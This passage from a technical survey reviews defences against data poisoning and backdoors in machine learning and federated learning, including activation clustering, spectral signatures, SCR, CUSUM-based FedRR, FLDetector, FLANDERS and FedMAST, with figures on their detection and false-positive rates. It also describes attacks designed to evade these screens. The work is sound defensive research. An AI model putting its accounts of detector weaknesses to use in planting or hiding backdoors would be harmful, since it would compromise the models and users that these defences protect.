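- Separation. The silhouette score compares each example's distance to its own group with its distance to the other. It approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and 0 when they run into each other.
- Reclassification. The operator trains a new model without the suspicious group and has it label that group. Good examples mostly get their original label back, while poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from.

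In the worked example, a perfect split gives groups of 950 and 50. A rule that discards any group below 10 per cent then removes all the poison and no good examples. If nothing is poisoned and the class splits roughly in half, the rule removes nothing, which is a clear advantage over spectral signatures. The cut-off is hard to choose, as some of the published splits show. Each cell gives the share of examples in the smaller group, followed by the silhouette score.

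| Class | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0s | 15% / 0.21 | 47% / 0.08 |
| Handwritten 2s | 15% / 0.10 | 43% / 0.08 |
| Handwritten 4s | 15% / 0.22 | 30% / 0.09 |
| Warning signs | 29% / 0.09 | 45% / 0.09 |
| Negative film reviews | 9% / 0.30 | 44% / 0.07 |

The poisoned warning signs and the clean 4s split almost identically. With the 35 per cent cut-off that Qi and colleagues used to test the method, a clean class of 1,000 that splits like the 4s would lose 300 good examples. The silhouette score has the same weakness, because the warning signs score 0.09 with or without poison. In a later test in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many clean sets scored at least as high as sets containing backdoor examples. Chen and colleagues also tried the gap statistic, with little success. Reclassification was right in every case they published,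 but it requires training another model.

Once the right group was identified, clustering separated poisoned from clean MNIST digits with 99.97 per cent accuracy when 10 per cent of each class was poisoned, compared with 58.6 per cent when Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs with a sticker as the trigger, or on film reviews that ended in a planted signature. But in these tests, roughly 10 per cent or more of a class was poisoned, at least twice the share in the worked example.

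### Tests in federated settings

Activations can also show which clients have bad data and what is wrong with it. In *Secure Federated Training*, Ovi, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2022) trained a digit classifier with 15 clients, three of them compromised. One added random values to its model, another swapped the labels of 0s and 1s, and the third labelled pictures of buses, helicopters and tanks as digits.

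The researchers first identified the three clients from the distribution of their model weights. To find the type of attack, they had each client reduce its last-layer activations with PCA and send them to the server, which compared the positions of the digits' clusters. The clusters for 0 and 1 had changed places on the client with swapped labels, and every cluster had moved on the client with pictures of vehicles. By elimination, the remaining client had altered its model. The global model had not converged after 75 rounds with the three clients included. Without them, it converged in 30 rounds when clients had similar data and in 40 when each held only two digits.

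This is useful for a small consortium, where a hospital that knows the type of attack can decide whether to clean its labels or inspect its software. The evidence about detection is thin because the researchers judged the plots by eye, used one client per type of attack, and gave no false-positive rate for the clusters. The clients also have to use the same principal components, since otherwise an axis can flip and make an honest client's clusters look swapped. Sending activations discloses more than sending an update, and a malicious client can fake them.

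The 2025 method of Ovi and Gangopadhyay begins on the device and doesn't need to send activations. A client divides its data into, say, five parts and trains five models, each without one part, so that every example gets a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. For each class j, the client computes a threshold t_j, the average probability that the models give to j for examples labelled j. If an example has a different label but its predicted probability for j is at least t_j, it is probably mislabelled. For example, if the threshold for birds is 0.8, the client would drop a picture labelled "airplane" that gets 0.9 for "bird".

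Ovi and Gangopadhyay report more than 85 per cent accuracy in finding mislabelled examples, but only up to a certain share of poisoned data. Above that share, the models learn the wrong labels as if they were right. For heavily poisoned clients, Ovi and Gangopadhyay compare clusters of activations instead. A backdoor should cause the same problem even at low shares, because each model still trains on about four-fifths of the triggered examples and can learn to predict the attacker's label.

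Demir and colleagues, who give the clearest error rates, tested a screen for attack messages relabelled as benign. The screen uses PCA to reduce each message's 22 features to two, finds two cluster centres with k-means, and flags any message labelled benign that lies closer to the malicious centre. Of 1,582 messages, 443 were poisoned. The screen had a detection rate of 78 per cent and wrongly flagged 27 per cent of benign messages. The paper calls the second figure the false-negative rate, but by its own definition it is the false-positive rate.

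If the other 1,139 messages were all benign, the screen caught about 346 poisoned messages and discarded about 308 good ones. Screening would then reduce the poisoned share of the messages from 28 to about 10 per cent. Despite the loss of good messages, removing the flagged ones and retraining improved recognition of attack messages by an average of 23 per cent. However, these figures come from a version that had the pre-attack labels. A real vehicle wouldn't have them, and without them the false-positive rate was higher for the same detection rate.

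Demir and colleagues screen for backdoors by flagging values more than two scaled median absolute deviations from the median, which improved recognition by 38.8 per cent. The screen examined only the two position coordinates, where the attacker had put the trigger. If clean values follow a normal distribution, about 4.6 per cent of them lie beyond the limit, so a vehicle with no poisoned data would still lose good data. The limit therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that a value beyond it has a probability of over 95 per cent of being an outlier.

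### Small data sets, rare classes and limited memory

A phone may hold 20 pictures of a class instead of 5,000. The guarantee that Tran and colleagues prove for spectral signatures requires a number of examples of the order of

d log n / ε

where d is the number of activations, n the number of examples and ε the poisoned share. Halving the poisoned share therefore doubles the requirement, apart from the logarithm. The formula leaves out a constant, so it can't tell an operator whether 20 pictures are enough. The approximate condition given earlier for PCA on updates offers a rough idea. With 512 activations and 50 poisoned examples in 1,000, the top direction begins to tilt towards the trigger when the shift exceeds about 3.9 standard deviations. With one poisoned example in 20, the same share, the shift has to exceed about 10.3.

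Group sizes also become unreliable. Suppose a clean class consists of two equally common kinds of picture, and two-means separates them perfectly. In a sample of 20, one kind will have fewer than seven pictures about 12 per cent of the time, so a 35 per cent cut-off would discard it. Rare classes have this problem even on a device with plenty of data overall. An owner may have thousands of photographs but only a handful of a particular relative, and losing a few of those does far more harm than losing a few from a large class.

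Storing activations is often manageable. For 10,000 examples, storing 512 activations per example takes about 20 MB and storing 8,192 takes about 330 MB, and the device can process one class at a time. The amount of training is harder to reduce. Spectral signatures require a complete second training run, reclassification requires an extra model, and five-part label screening requires five. Chen and colleagues repaired an MNIST model with less training by giving the poisoned examples their correct labels and continuing to train on those alone. This took 14 passes over the relabelled examples, compared with 80 over the whole data set when they retrained from scratch.

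A device can skip the first training run by taking activations from the model the server sent it. But both methods rely on the network having learned the trigger, and if only one phone has the poisoned data, the shared model may never have been trained on it. A few local training steps may begin to plant the trigger without making it stand out in the activations.

### When poisoned and clean examples do not separate

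Both methods assume that poisoned and clean examples have clearly different activations. Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker who doesn't control the training can still build poison for which this assumption largely fails. They compared six ordinary attacks with two of their own on CIFAR-10, each using 150 mislabelled poisoned pictures. The table includes SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures that uses a robust estimate of the normal variation. The last column gives the attack success rate after screening and retraining.

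| Screen | Detection rate, ordinary attacks | Detection rate, new attacks | Success of new attacks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13% and 10% | 62% and 93% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% and 0% | 76% and 98% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% and 0% | 69% and 95% |

Under the new attacks, SPECTRE went from catching nearly all the poisoned pictures to catching almost none. A boundary fitted with knowledge of which pictures were poisoned still partly separated them from the clean ones. The new attacks also became easier to detect as the number of poisoned pictures rose towards 1,000. On a set of traffic signs, spectral signatures caught 43 and 74 per cent of the new poison, but also discarded 18 and 25 per cent of the clean data.

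*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) argues that no screen can work without some assumption about the data or the attack. A trigger is a feature that predicts a label, but many innocent features do too. If someone always photographs her dog on the same red sofa, the sofa predicts "dog" in her phone's data just as a planted patch would.

One response is to change how the model learns from poisoned examples instead of trying to identify them. The defence in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) steers poisoned and benign features into separate branches of the network during training. It reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 80.8 to 1.9 per cent against poison designed to resemble benign examples. The attack depended on a special training objective that the defended model did not use, so the test was fairly favourable to the defence.

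*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also screens examples, but with the help of about 30 trusted examples per class. For each suspect example, it finds the weighted average of trusted activations from the same class that best matches the example's activation, then subtracts that average. This removes much of the ordinary variation that can hide a trigger. The method then looks for a shift shared by many of the remainders in a class. If one class has a far larger shift than the others, the method flags the examples in that class that lie furthest along the shift, using a threshold based on the trusted examples.

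They tested it against one of the two attacks from Qi and colleagues.

| Data set | SCR, detection rate / false-positive rate | SPECTRE, detection rate / false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.6% / 3.6% | 83.4% / 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8% / 0.6% | 17.2% / 0.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 98.7% / 0.3% | 56.0% / 0.1% |

SCR did better than SPECTRE, even though Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the attacked class and the number of poisoned examples. But their CIFAR-10 test used 500 poisoned pictures, compared with 150 in the earlier experiment, which probably made the attack easier to detect. SPECTRE's detection rate rose from 7 per cent in the earlier experiment to 83 per cent in theirs, although the two experiments also used different networks.

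SCR removed nothing from the three data sets when they were clean, but without its comparison between classes, the false-positive rate rose to between 47 and 63 per cent. A phone may not have enough classes for that comparison. SCR measures how far each class's shift lies from the median shift, in units of the median absolute deviation, and examines a class only if the result exceeds 10. With two classes, both lie equally far from the median, so neither can score above 1 and the phone would never flag anything. Someone also has to check 30 pictures per class to serve as trusted examples, and if these come from the same photo library as the poison, they may be poisoned as well.

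## Accumulating evidence over rounds with CUSUM

The methods so far mostly check one round, or one set of examples, at a time. An attacker who changes each update slightly can pass these checks, because the change is no larger than ordinary noise. The same small change repeated over many rounds is much less likely to be noise. A CUSUM chart takes one score per round, such as the length of a client's PCA residual, and adds up the amounts by which the score exceeds its normal level.

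### From the likelihood ratio to the chart

Let Z_t be a client's score in round t, scaled so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when nobody attacks. Suppose an attack raises the mean to δ and the scores follow a normal distribution. The log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a score is with the attack than without it, is

log f₁(Z_t) / f₀(Z_t) = δZ_t − δ²/2 = δ(Z_t − δ/2)

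Scores above δ/2 are therefore evidence of an attack, and scores below it are evidence against one. The server doesn't know when an attack might begin, so it considers every possible starting round and uses the one with the highest total. This amounts to setting the running total back to zero whenever it would become negative. Dividing by the constant δ gives the chart:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + Z_t − k), with S_0 = 0

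Here k = δ/2, where δ is the shift the server wants to catch. The server raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. Without the reset, 100 honest rounds with k = 0.5 would leave an average total of −50. An attack with a shift of 1 adds 0.5 per round, so it would take about 100 rounds to bring the total back to zero.

In the following example, k is 0.5, h is 5 and the attack begins in round 5.

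| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score Z | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Total S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.3 |

CUSUM raises the alarm in round 10, the sixth poisoned round. The highest score is 2.1, which an honest client exceeds about once in 56 rounds, so no round looks alarming on its own.

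According to TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection*, E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM chart in 1954 for industrial quality control, where existing charts flagged single extreme measurements but often missed small, persistent shifts. Page's paper did not include the likelihood-ratio interpretation or a proof of optimality. In 1971 Lorden proved that, to a first approximation, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case detection delay as the permitted time between false alarms becomes very long. The worst case covers both the least favourable time for the change to start and the least favourable scores before it. In 1986 Moustakides proved that the result is exact for any permitted time between false alarms.

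These proofs assume that the scores are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known. If the size of the shift is unknown, the server can use a generalised likelihood ratio, which tries a range of shifts and uses the one that fits best. The server must then store past scores, whereas an ordinary CUSUM chart stores only the current total.

### How long an alarm takes

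The average run length is the mean number of rounds until an alarm. For independent normal scores with standard deviation 1, the statistician David Siegmund's approximation is

average run length ≈ (exp(−2Db) + 2Db − 1) / (2D²)

where D is the true shift minus k, and b = h + 1.166. When D = 0, the formula becomes b². The 1.166 corrects for the fact that the total usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing exactly on it.

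The table compares two CUSUM settings with a test applied to each round separately, which flags any score above 3.07. All three have the same average time to a false alarm. Shifts are measured in standard deviations of the honest score.

| Shift | Single-round test | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 938 rounds | 938 rounds | 938 rounds |
| 0.25 | 418 | 142 | 93 |
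| 0.5 | 197 | 38 | 31 |
| 1 | 52 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

CUSUM helps most with small and moderate shifts, such as those that remain after summing has diluted one client's change. For a shift of 3, the single-round test is slightly faster. With a smaller k, CUSUM catches weaker attacks sooner but stronger ones later.

Raising the threshold h makes false alarms much rarer and delays detection only slightly. With k = 0.5, each extra unit of h multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7 and adds only two rounds to the delay in detecting a shift of 1. More generally, the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold while the delay grows linearly, according to TU Berlin.

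An honest client's chart runs for an average of 938 rounds before a false alarm, but run lengths vary widely, and the chance of a false alarm within 200 rounds is roughly 19 per cent. If the server keeps a separate chart for each of 100 honest clients and the charts are independent, there will be a false alarm about every 9 rounds, or about 21 in a training run of 200 rounds. To get back to one false alarm in 938 rounds across the whole group, the server has to raise h from 5 to about 9.6, which increases the delay in detecting a shift of 1 from 10 rounds to between 19 and 20.

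### FedRR

Xie, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring*, combine PCA with one CUSUM chart per client. Their method, FedRR, works as follows:

1. The server collects every client's update for 50 rounds, on the assumption that nobody attacks during this time. It then computes enough principal components to explain, for example, 95 or 99 per cent of the variance.
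2. In each later round, it computes the length of every update's residual.
3. It ranks the K clients from 1 for the smallest residual to K for the largest.
4. It converts each rank to a normal score, Z = Φ⁻¹((rank − U)/K), where U is a random number between 0 and 1, and Φ⁻¹ gives the point on the standard normal curve below which that proportion of values lies.
5. It adds each client's score to that client's chart. When the highest total exceeds a threshold H, the server raises an alarm and names the client with that total as the attacker.

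With five clients, the scores are as follows.

| Rank of residual | Range of scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (largest) | above 0.84 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 3 | −0.25 to 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.84 to −0.25 | −0.53 |
| 1 (smallest) | below −0.84 | −1.40 |

The experiment used MNIST digits and a network with 4.3 million parameters. Five clients with identically distributed data took part in every round, and one of them began attacking after the 50 clean rounds. Xie and colleagues compared FedRR with the same chart applied to the length of the whole update. They set both to give a false alarm every 30 rounds on average. This interval is shorter than is usual in quality control, and they chose it because training the network repeatedly was slow. The table gives the average number of rounds until an alarm, with the range across three settings of the chart.

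| Attack | FedRR | Chart on update lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on 1 in 250 examples | 4.4–4.8 | 7.9–8.1 |
| Noise added to the training pictures | 4.6–5.1 | 8.1–8.4 |
| Noise added to the model parameters | 4.1–4.4 | 21.1–22.3 |

The largest gap is for noise added to the parameters. In a model this large, random noise is almost at right angles to any small set of components, so nearly all of it ends up in the residual. Suppose an honest update has length 1 and a residual of length 0.2, and the attacker adds noise of length 0.2. The update's length grows by 2 per cent, to √(1 + 0.04) = 1.02, but the residual grows by 41 per cent, to √(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.28.

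For this attack, the chart on update lengths took 21 to 22 rounds to raise an alarm, not much less than the 30 rounds it takes when nobody attacks. Many of its alarms may therefore have flagged an honest client. The paper reports only the time to the first alarm, not the share of alarms that flagged the right client, so these delays can't confirm the paper's claim that FedRR identifies attackers accurately.

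FedRR's detection delays are close to the minimum its ranks allow. A client with the largest residual in every round gains 1.40 per round on average before the chart subtracts its reference value. At the published thresholds, such a client takes about 4.1 to 4.5 rounds to trigger an alarm, however extreme its updates are. The measured delays for parameter noise are almost the same, which suggests the attacker had the largest residual in nearly every round.

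The FedRR paper uses its reference value, d, inconsistently, and anyone implementing the method has to resolve this. The printed formula subtracts d/2 from each score, but the recommended d is already half the score expected under attack. Following both would subtract only a quarter of the expected score, instead of the half derived from the likelihood ratio.

The published thresholds suggest that the formula is wrong and the advice is right. They are 3.84, 3.28 and 2.77 for d = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the chart subtracts d, Siegmund's approximation gives 30 to 32 rounds between false alarms across the five clients, close to the intended 30. If it subtracts d/2, the interval is only 8 to 11 rounds. The minimum delays calculated above assume the chart subtracts d. A server that used the paper's formula with its thresholds would probably raise about three times as many false alarms as intended.

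### What ranks fix and what they discard

In most detectors, the false-positive rate depends on the distribution of honest scores, which nobody knows in advance. Ranks avoid this problem when all clients draw their data from the same distribution. Every ordering of honest clients is then equally likely, whatever the model or the size of the updates. Xie and colleagues prove this, and also that the rankings are independent between rounds. The server can therefore find the threshold H before training by simulating random orderings. The simulation also accounts for the slight dependence between charts, which arises because one client's high rank pushes the others down.

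The choice of components affects how well FedRR detects attacks but not its false-alarm rate, because even with useless components, all honest clients are equally likely to have the largest residual.

The proof requires each client to train on fresh data in every round, but phones and hospitals usually train on much the same examples each time. If one client's sample is slightly unusual, its residual may be large round after round, even though its data come from the same distribution as everyone else's. Each round's ordering is still random from the server's point of view, but successive orderings are similar, so CUSUM can accumulate the same client's deviations. Xie and colleagues leave data that are correlated over time to future work.

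Ranks also discard size, so a residual 1 per cent larger than the next one gets the same rank as a residual a thousand times larger. With five clients, the average score can't exceed 1.40, so even a blatant attack takes several rounds to detect. That maximum rises to about 2.67 with 100 clients. A server can compensate by separately limiting the length of any single update.

When several clients attack, they split the top ranks, which lowers each attacker's average score. If two of five clients attack and share ranks 4 and 5 equally, each averages 0.97 instead of 1.40. Ranks also can't be used to detect a change that all the clients' updates share.

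### When updates shrink as training converges

A chart that uses raw scores requires an estimate of their normal level, but honest updates usually become shorter as training converges. Suppose a server standardises a client's scores using the first 50 rounds, and the honest average then falls by half a standard deviation. An attack that raises the scores by 1 standard deviation now appears as a shift of 0.5, and with k = 0.5 and h = 5 it takes 38 rounds to detect instead of 10.

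Other scores may rise because components computed from early rounds may fit later updates less well, which increases every client's residual. If the honest average rises by half a standard deviation, each honest client has a false alarm about every 38 rounds instead of every 938. Xie and colleagues checked 500 rounds of updates and found that far fewer components than updates explained 95 to 99.9 per cent of the variance. However, they recomputed the components as new updates arrived, so their result doesn't show that components from the first 50 rounds remain suitable for the next 450.

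The simplest remedy is to compare clients within the same round, either by ranking their scores or by measuring each score's distance from the median. Both methods cancel out changes that all clients share, but they require several comparable clients in each round, most of them honest.

The server can instead update the baseline from recent rounds, but a persistent attack can then contaminate it, as it can with PCA. With a window of 20 rounds, ten rounds of attack poison half the window and halve the attack's apparent shift. The server can stop updating a client's baseline while that client's total is high, though an honest client whose data have permanently changed would then remain under suspicion.

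### When clients have different data

Comparing clients with one another can cause false alarms when their data differ. An honest client with unusual data may have a high score in every round, which CUSUM treats as a persistent attack. With the settings above, a client whose average score is half a standard deviation above the others' causes a false alarm every 38 rounds, and one whose average is a full standard deviation above causes one every 10 rounds. Accumulation makes these false alarms worse than in a single-round test because it wrongly flags the same clients repeatedly.

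Xie and colleagues call the assumption of similar clients a major limitation of FedRR. They suggest that later work look for a score that has the same distribution for every honest client but changes under attack.

The server can give each client its own baseline. It first subtracts the round's median score from the client's score, which removes the common trend, and then subtracts the amount by which that client usually differs from the median. A client with permanently unusual data then has an average adjusted score near zero, and the chart reacts only if the client's behaviour changes.

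The baseline has to be accurate, because CUSUM accumulates any error in it. With 25 clean rounds, the estimated average typically differs from the true one by 0.2 standard deviations. If the estimate is 0.2 standard deviations too low, an honest client triggers a false alarm about every 200 rounds instead of every 938. If it is 0.4 too low, the interval falls to 60 rounds. Individual baselines also fail against a client that is malicious from the start, because its poisoned updates define what counts as normal.

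FedRR's published delays come only from tests on clients with identical data. They don't show how often its charts would flag honest clients with unusual data, so the operator of a server with such clients would have to measure that rate.

### When clients appear in few rounds

In FedRR's experiment, every client participates in every round, which is realistic for a few hospitals but not for a fleet of phones. If a client misses a round, the server can keep that client's CUSUM total unchanged until it returns. This works with normal scores because an honest client's score has the same distribution whether the server ranks it among 5 clients or 50.

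Detection takes more rounds when the server samples only some of the clients. If it draws ten of 100 clients per round, a shift of 1 still takes about ten appearances to detect, but these now take about 100 rounds. Since only ten charts change in any round, the whole group has a false alarm about every 94 rounds. A client needs about 250 rounds to supply 25 scores for its own baseline, and the model may have changed considerably by then.

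In large fleets, keeping a separate chart for each phone is too slow to be useful. With ten million phones and 1,000 per round, each phone takes part about once in 10,000 rounds, so ten appearances take about 100,000 rounds. The server could instead keep a chart for each region or software version, but this would detect only attacks concentrated in one group, and the alarm wouldn't identify the phones responsible.

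### Predicting a client's next update

A client's history can also be used to predict what it should send next. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, do this with an estimate of the loss function's curvature, which determines how a gradient changes when the model moves:

predicted update = client's previous update + H(w_t − w_(t−1))

Here w_t is the current model and w_(t−1) is the previous one. H approximates the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The server estimates a single H for all clients from the last ten rounds of global models and aggregated updates. In this method, clients send gradients, which the server subtracts from the model.

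Suppose the model has one parameter, which moves from 1.0 to 0.9, and the loss has a curvature of 2. Every honest client's gradient should change by 2 × (−0.1) = −0.2.

| Client | Previous gradient | Predicted | Sent | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Honest client B, with different data | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Attacker who always flips A's sign | −2.0 | −2.2 | −1.8 | 0.4 |
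| Attacker who has just begun flipping | 2.0 | 1.8 | −1.8 | 3.6 |

Clients A and B disagree about the right model, but the server predicts both clients' updates correctly because it starts from each client's own previous update. This in effect gives each client its own baseline, although data that also change the curvature will cause errors. The method catches an attacker who has just begun much more easily than one who flips every update. The paper's proof is for clients that reverse their updates in every round, but its algebra treats the attacker's previous update as honest, so it overstates the error that a consistent attacker would cause.

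FLDetector divides each client's error by the total for the round, which removes changes in scale that all clients share, and averages the result over ten rounds. If the gap statistic finds more than one group among these averages, the server splits the clients using two-means and flags the group with the larger errors. It then removes those clients and restarts training from the beginning.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with 28 per cent of clients malicious and all clients participating in every round. They split the CIFAR-10 data unevenly among 100 clients, and for FEMNIST they used 300 clients, each holding one writer's characters. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate.

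| Attack | FEMNIST, plain averaging | FEMNIST, median | CIFAR-10, plain averaging | CIFAR-10, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 10% | 100% / 0% |
| Scaled backdoor | 100% / 20% | 100% / 0% | 86% / 11% | 100% / 0% |
| Backdoor split among clients | 100% / 11% | 100% / 0% | 89% / 11% | 100% / 0% |
| A Little Is Enough | 100% / 10% | 100% / 0% | 64% / 14% | 93% / 15% |

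A Little Is Enough is a backdoor attack that keeps poisoned updates within a range that robust aggregation rules accept. The results are much better when the server combines updates with a median. Zhang and colleagues suggest that robust rules keep the poison out of the data used to estimate the curvature. FEMNIST provides the more convincing evidence about non-identical data because its clients differ in their real handwriting.

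Detection was worse without the curvature term. When the server predicted that each client would repeat its previous update, the method caught only 14 per cent of attackers in the last FEMNIST test with the median, and wrongly flagged 69 per cent of honest clients. Using the length of the update as the score caught no attackers and flagged 89 per cent of honest clients.

Detecting most of the attackers didn't always stop the backdoor. On MNIST with plain averaging, FLDetector caught 89 per cent of the attackers sending scaled updates, but the backdoor still worked 99.6 per cent of the time after they were removed. The few remaining attackers were enough to keep it working, so FLDetector also needs a robust aggregation rule.

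In a test where attacks began in round 50, FLDetector detected them around round 60, a delay similar to CUSUM's for a shift of 1. False alarms are harder to compare. CUSUM's run length accounts for checking every round, whereas FLDetector repeats its gap test each round without adjusting for the number of tests. The published false-positive rates come from runs with attackers, so they don't show how often an attack-free run would restart unnecessarily.

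### Forecasting all clients together

Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, forecast all the clients' models at once. Their method, FLANDERS, arranges the models as the columns of a matrix Θ_t and uses a matrix autoregression:

Θ_t ≈ A Θ_(t−1) B

Matrix A describes how parameters influence one another from one round to the next, and matrix B describes how clients influence one another. The server fits both matrices to recent rounds, forecasts the current models, and scores each client by the squared distance between its forecast and actual models. It keeps a fixed number of the lowest-scoring clients. Before the next forecast, it replaces each rejected model with the same client's previous model or the global model, so that poisoned models don't contaminate the baseline.

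The tests used 100 clients with uneven data (α = 0.5), all of which took part in every round. When 20 per cent of clients were malicious, FLANDERS caught every attacker and flagged no honest clients in 13 of 16 combinations of attack and data set. The other three all involved one attack, which searches for the change that most distorts the combined model. The detection rate against this attack was 13 per cent on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, worse than choosing clients at random, and 58 per cent on CIFAR-10. When 80 per cent of clients were malicious, FLANDERS made no errors. Gabrielli and colleagues suggest that the attack becomes more aggressive, and so easier to notice, when most clients are malicious.

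In every published result, the share of flagged clients that were malicious equals the share of malicious clients that were flagged, which happens when the server flags exactly as many clients as there are attackers. The operator has to choose how many clients to keep, although the paper describes FLANDERS as needing no prior knowledge of the number of attackers. FLANDERS therefore rejects honest clients in every attack-free round, as divide-and-conquer does. In the MNIST test with the 13 per cent detection rate, about 17 of the 20 flagged clients were honest, a false-positive rate of 22 per cent.

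In the same experiments, FLDetector did about as well as random choice, with a detection rate between 18 and 22 per cent when 20 per cent of clients were malicious. Gabrielli and colleagues chose a new random set of attackers in each round, so every client was malicious about a fifth of the time and none had a consistently worse history than the others. FLDetector's ten-round average can't work under these conditions, and a CUSUM chart for each client would have the same problem. The result matters for attackers who can move between devices, but it doesn't contradict the earlier tests, in which the same clients attacked throughout.

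It is also unclear how much FLANDERS benefits from forecasting. To limit computation, the server uses a random sample of 500 parameters. Matrix A then has 250,000 coefficients and matrix B has 10,000, but the two past rounds used for fitting provide at most 100,000 numbers to predict, so many different pairs of matrices would fit those rounds equally well.

Partial participation leaves even less history to use. A client has a forecast only if it also took part in the previous round. If the server draws ten of 100 clients per round, only one of the ten has a forecast on average. The server scores the others by their distance from the current global model, which puts honest clients with unusual data at a disadvantage.

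### Testing the averaged model

Bonnerjee, Karmakar and Wu (2026), in *Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning*, propose a test that doesn't need a history for each client. It follows the average of the clients' models over time. Let Ȳ_t be the mean of this averaged model over all iterations up to t. The test statistic is

R_t = max over s ≤ t of s|Ȳ_s − Ȳ_t|

Suppose a parameter stays near 1.0 for 100 iterations, and an attack then holds it at 1.2 for the next 100. Its mean is 1.0 over the first 100 iterations and 1.1 over all 200, so R_200 is about 100 × 0.1 = 10. Like CUSUM, the statistic grows as a small change persists.

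To detect an unusually high R_t, the server needs a threshold based on how R_t behaves without an attack. Bonnerjee and colleagues prove that a simulated process with normal noise can approximate the averaged model's path closely enough to provide this threshold. The simulation requires estimates of the curvature of the loss and the variation in clients' gradients. The formula in the paper's main text uses a separate quantile for each iteration. If the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent at each iteration, the chance of at least one over the whole run is higher. An operator who wants to control that overall chance should instead set the threshold from the distribution of the highest value R_t reaches during a run without an attack.

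The theory allows clients to have different data, which FedRR's does not. Once the server has the estimates for the simulation, the test needs only the averaged model, so the monitoring itself could work on sums. However, the test can't identify the attacker, and averaging dilutes a single client's shift.

The main obstacle is that the method assumes strong convexity, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. Regularised linear models can satisfy this, but neural networks generally don't. The computation is also heavy, since each simulated step takes on the order of d² operations for d parameters, or 10¹² for a model with a million. The main simulations use 500 iterations and 10 to 50 clients to check how closely the simulated paths match real ones. They support the approximation but don't measure how often or how quickly the test would detect an attack.

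## Setting thresholds and acting on an alarm

A detector scores each contribution, but the operator has to decide how high a score must be to trigger an alarm and what the server does next. Both decisions depend on how rare attackers are.

### Most alarms are false when attackers are rare

If 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious, a detector with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 13.5 per cent false-positive rate flags nine malicious clients and about 134 honest ones. Only about 6 per cent of the clients it flags are malicious. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of attackers.

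| Malicious clients among 1,000 | Malicious clients flagged | Honest clients flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 95 | 74% |
| 100 | 90 | 122 | 43% |
| 10 | 9 | 134 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 135 | 0.7% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a client is malicious by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.9/0.135, or about 6.7. With 10 attackers, the odds rise from 1:99 to 6.7:99. For half the flagged clients to be malicious, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.9 per cent with 10 attackers and to 0.09 per cent with one.

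Most experiments assume shares of compromised clients like those in the top rows of the table. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that such high shares are unrealistic in large production systems, because an attacker would have to take over a vast number of devices. The argument doesn't apply to a consortium of ten hospitals, where one compromised member is already 10 per cent. It also assumes that an attacker can't easily register fake clients. In *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (2023), Yan, Zhang and colleagues left fake clients out of their tests because they doubted that attackers could inject them at will, but FoolsGold was designed for that attack. An operator therefore needs to know how hard it is to enrol a client before estimating how many are malicious.

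False alarms also accumulate over repeated rounds. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent per round, an honest client that takes part in 200 rounds has an 87 per cent chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Reducing that chance to 5 per cent requires a rate of about 1 in 3,900 per round. Keeping the chance of any false flag among 100 such clients to 5 per cent requires a rate of about 1 in 390,000. These figures assume that flags are independent. If false flags fall repeatedly on the same clients, fewer clients receive one, but those clients receive many.

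### FedMAST and its false positives

The 13.5 per cent in the example is the average false-positive rate of FedMAST, a detector that Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, designed for backdoors that can evade any single test. The server computes four main scores:

- The round score compares 22 features of an update, such as its length, its direction and the size of the change in particular layers, with those of the other updates in the round.
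- The pair score examines four pairs of these features together, on the theory that an attacker who suppresses one feature will disturb the other.
- The history score compares the features with those of updates that the server accepted earlier.
- The drift score is a running average of how a client's layer changes differ from other clients' in their singular values. It keeps the sign of each difference, so small deviations in a constant direction don't cancel out.

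The server flags an update if at least two of the first three scores exceed their thresholds, or if the drift score exceeds its own. It normally drops flagged updates and averages the rest, though it can readmit some so that five remain. In suspicious rounds, it takes the coordinate-wise median of the accepted updates instead of the average. If fewer than three updates remain, it keeps the old model.

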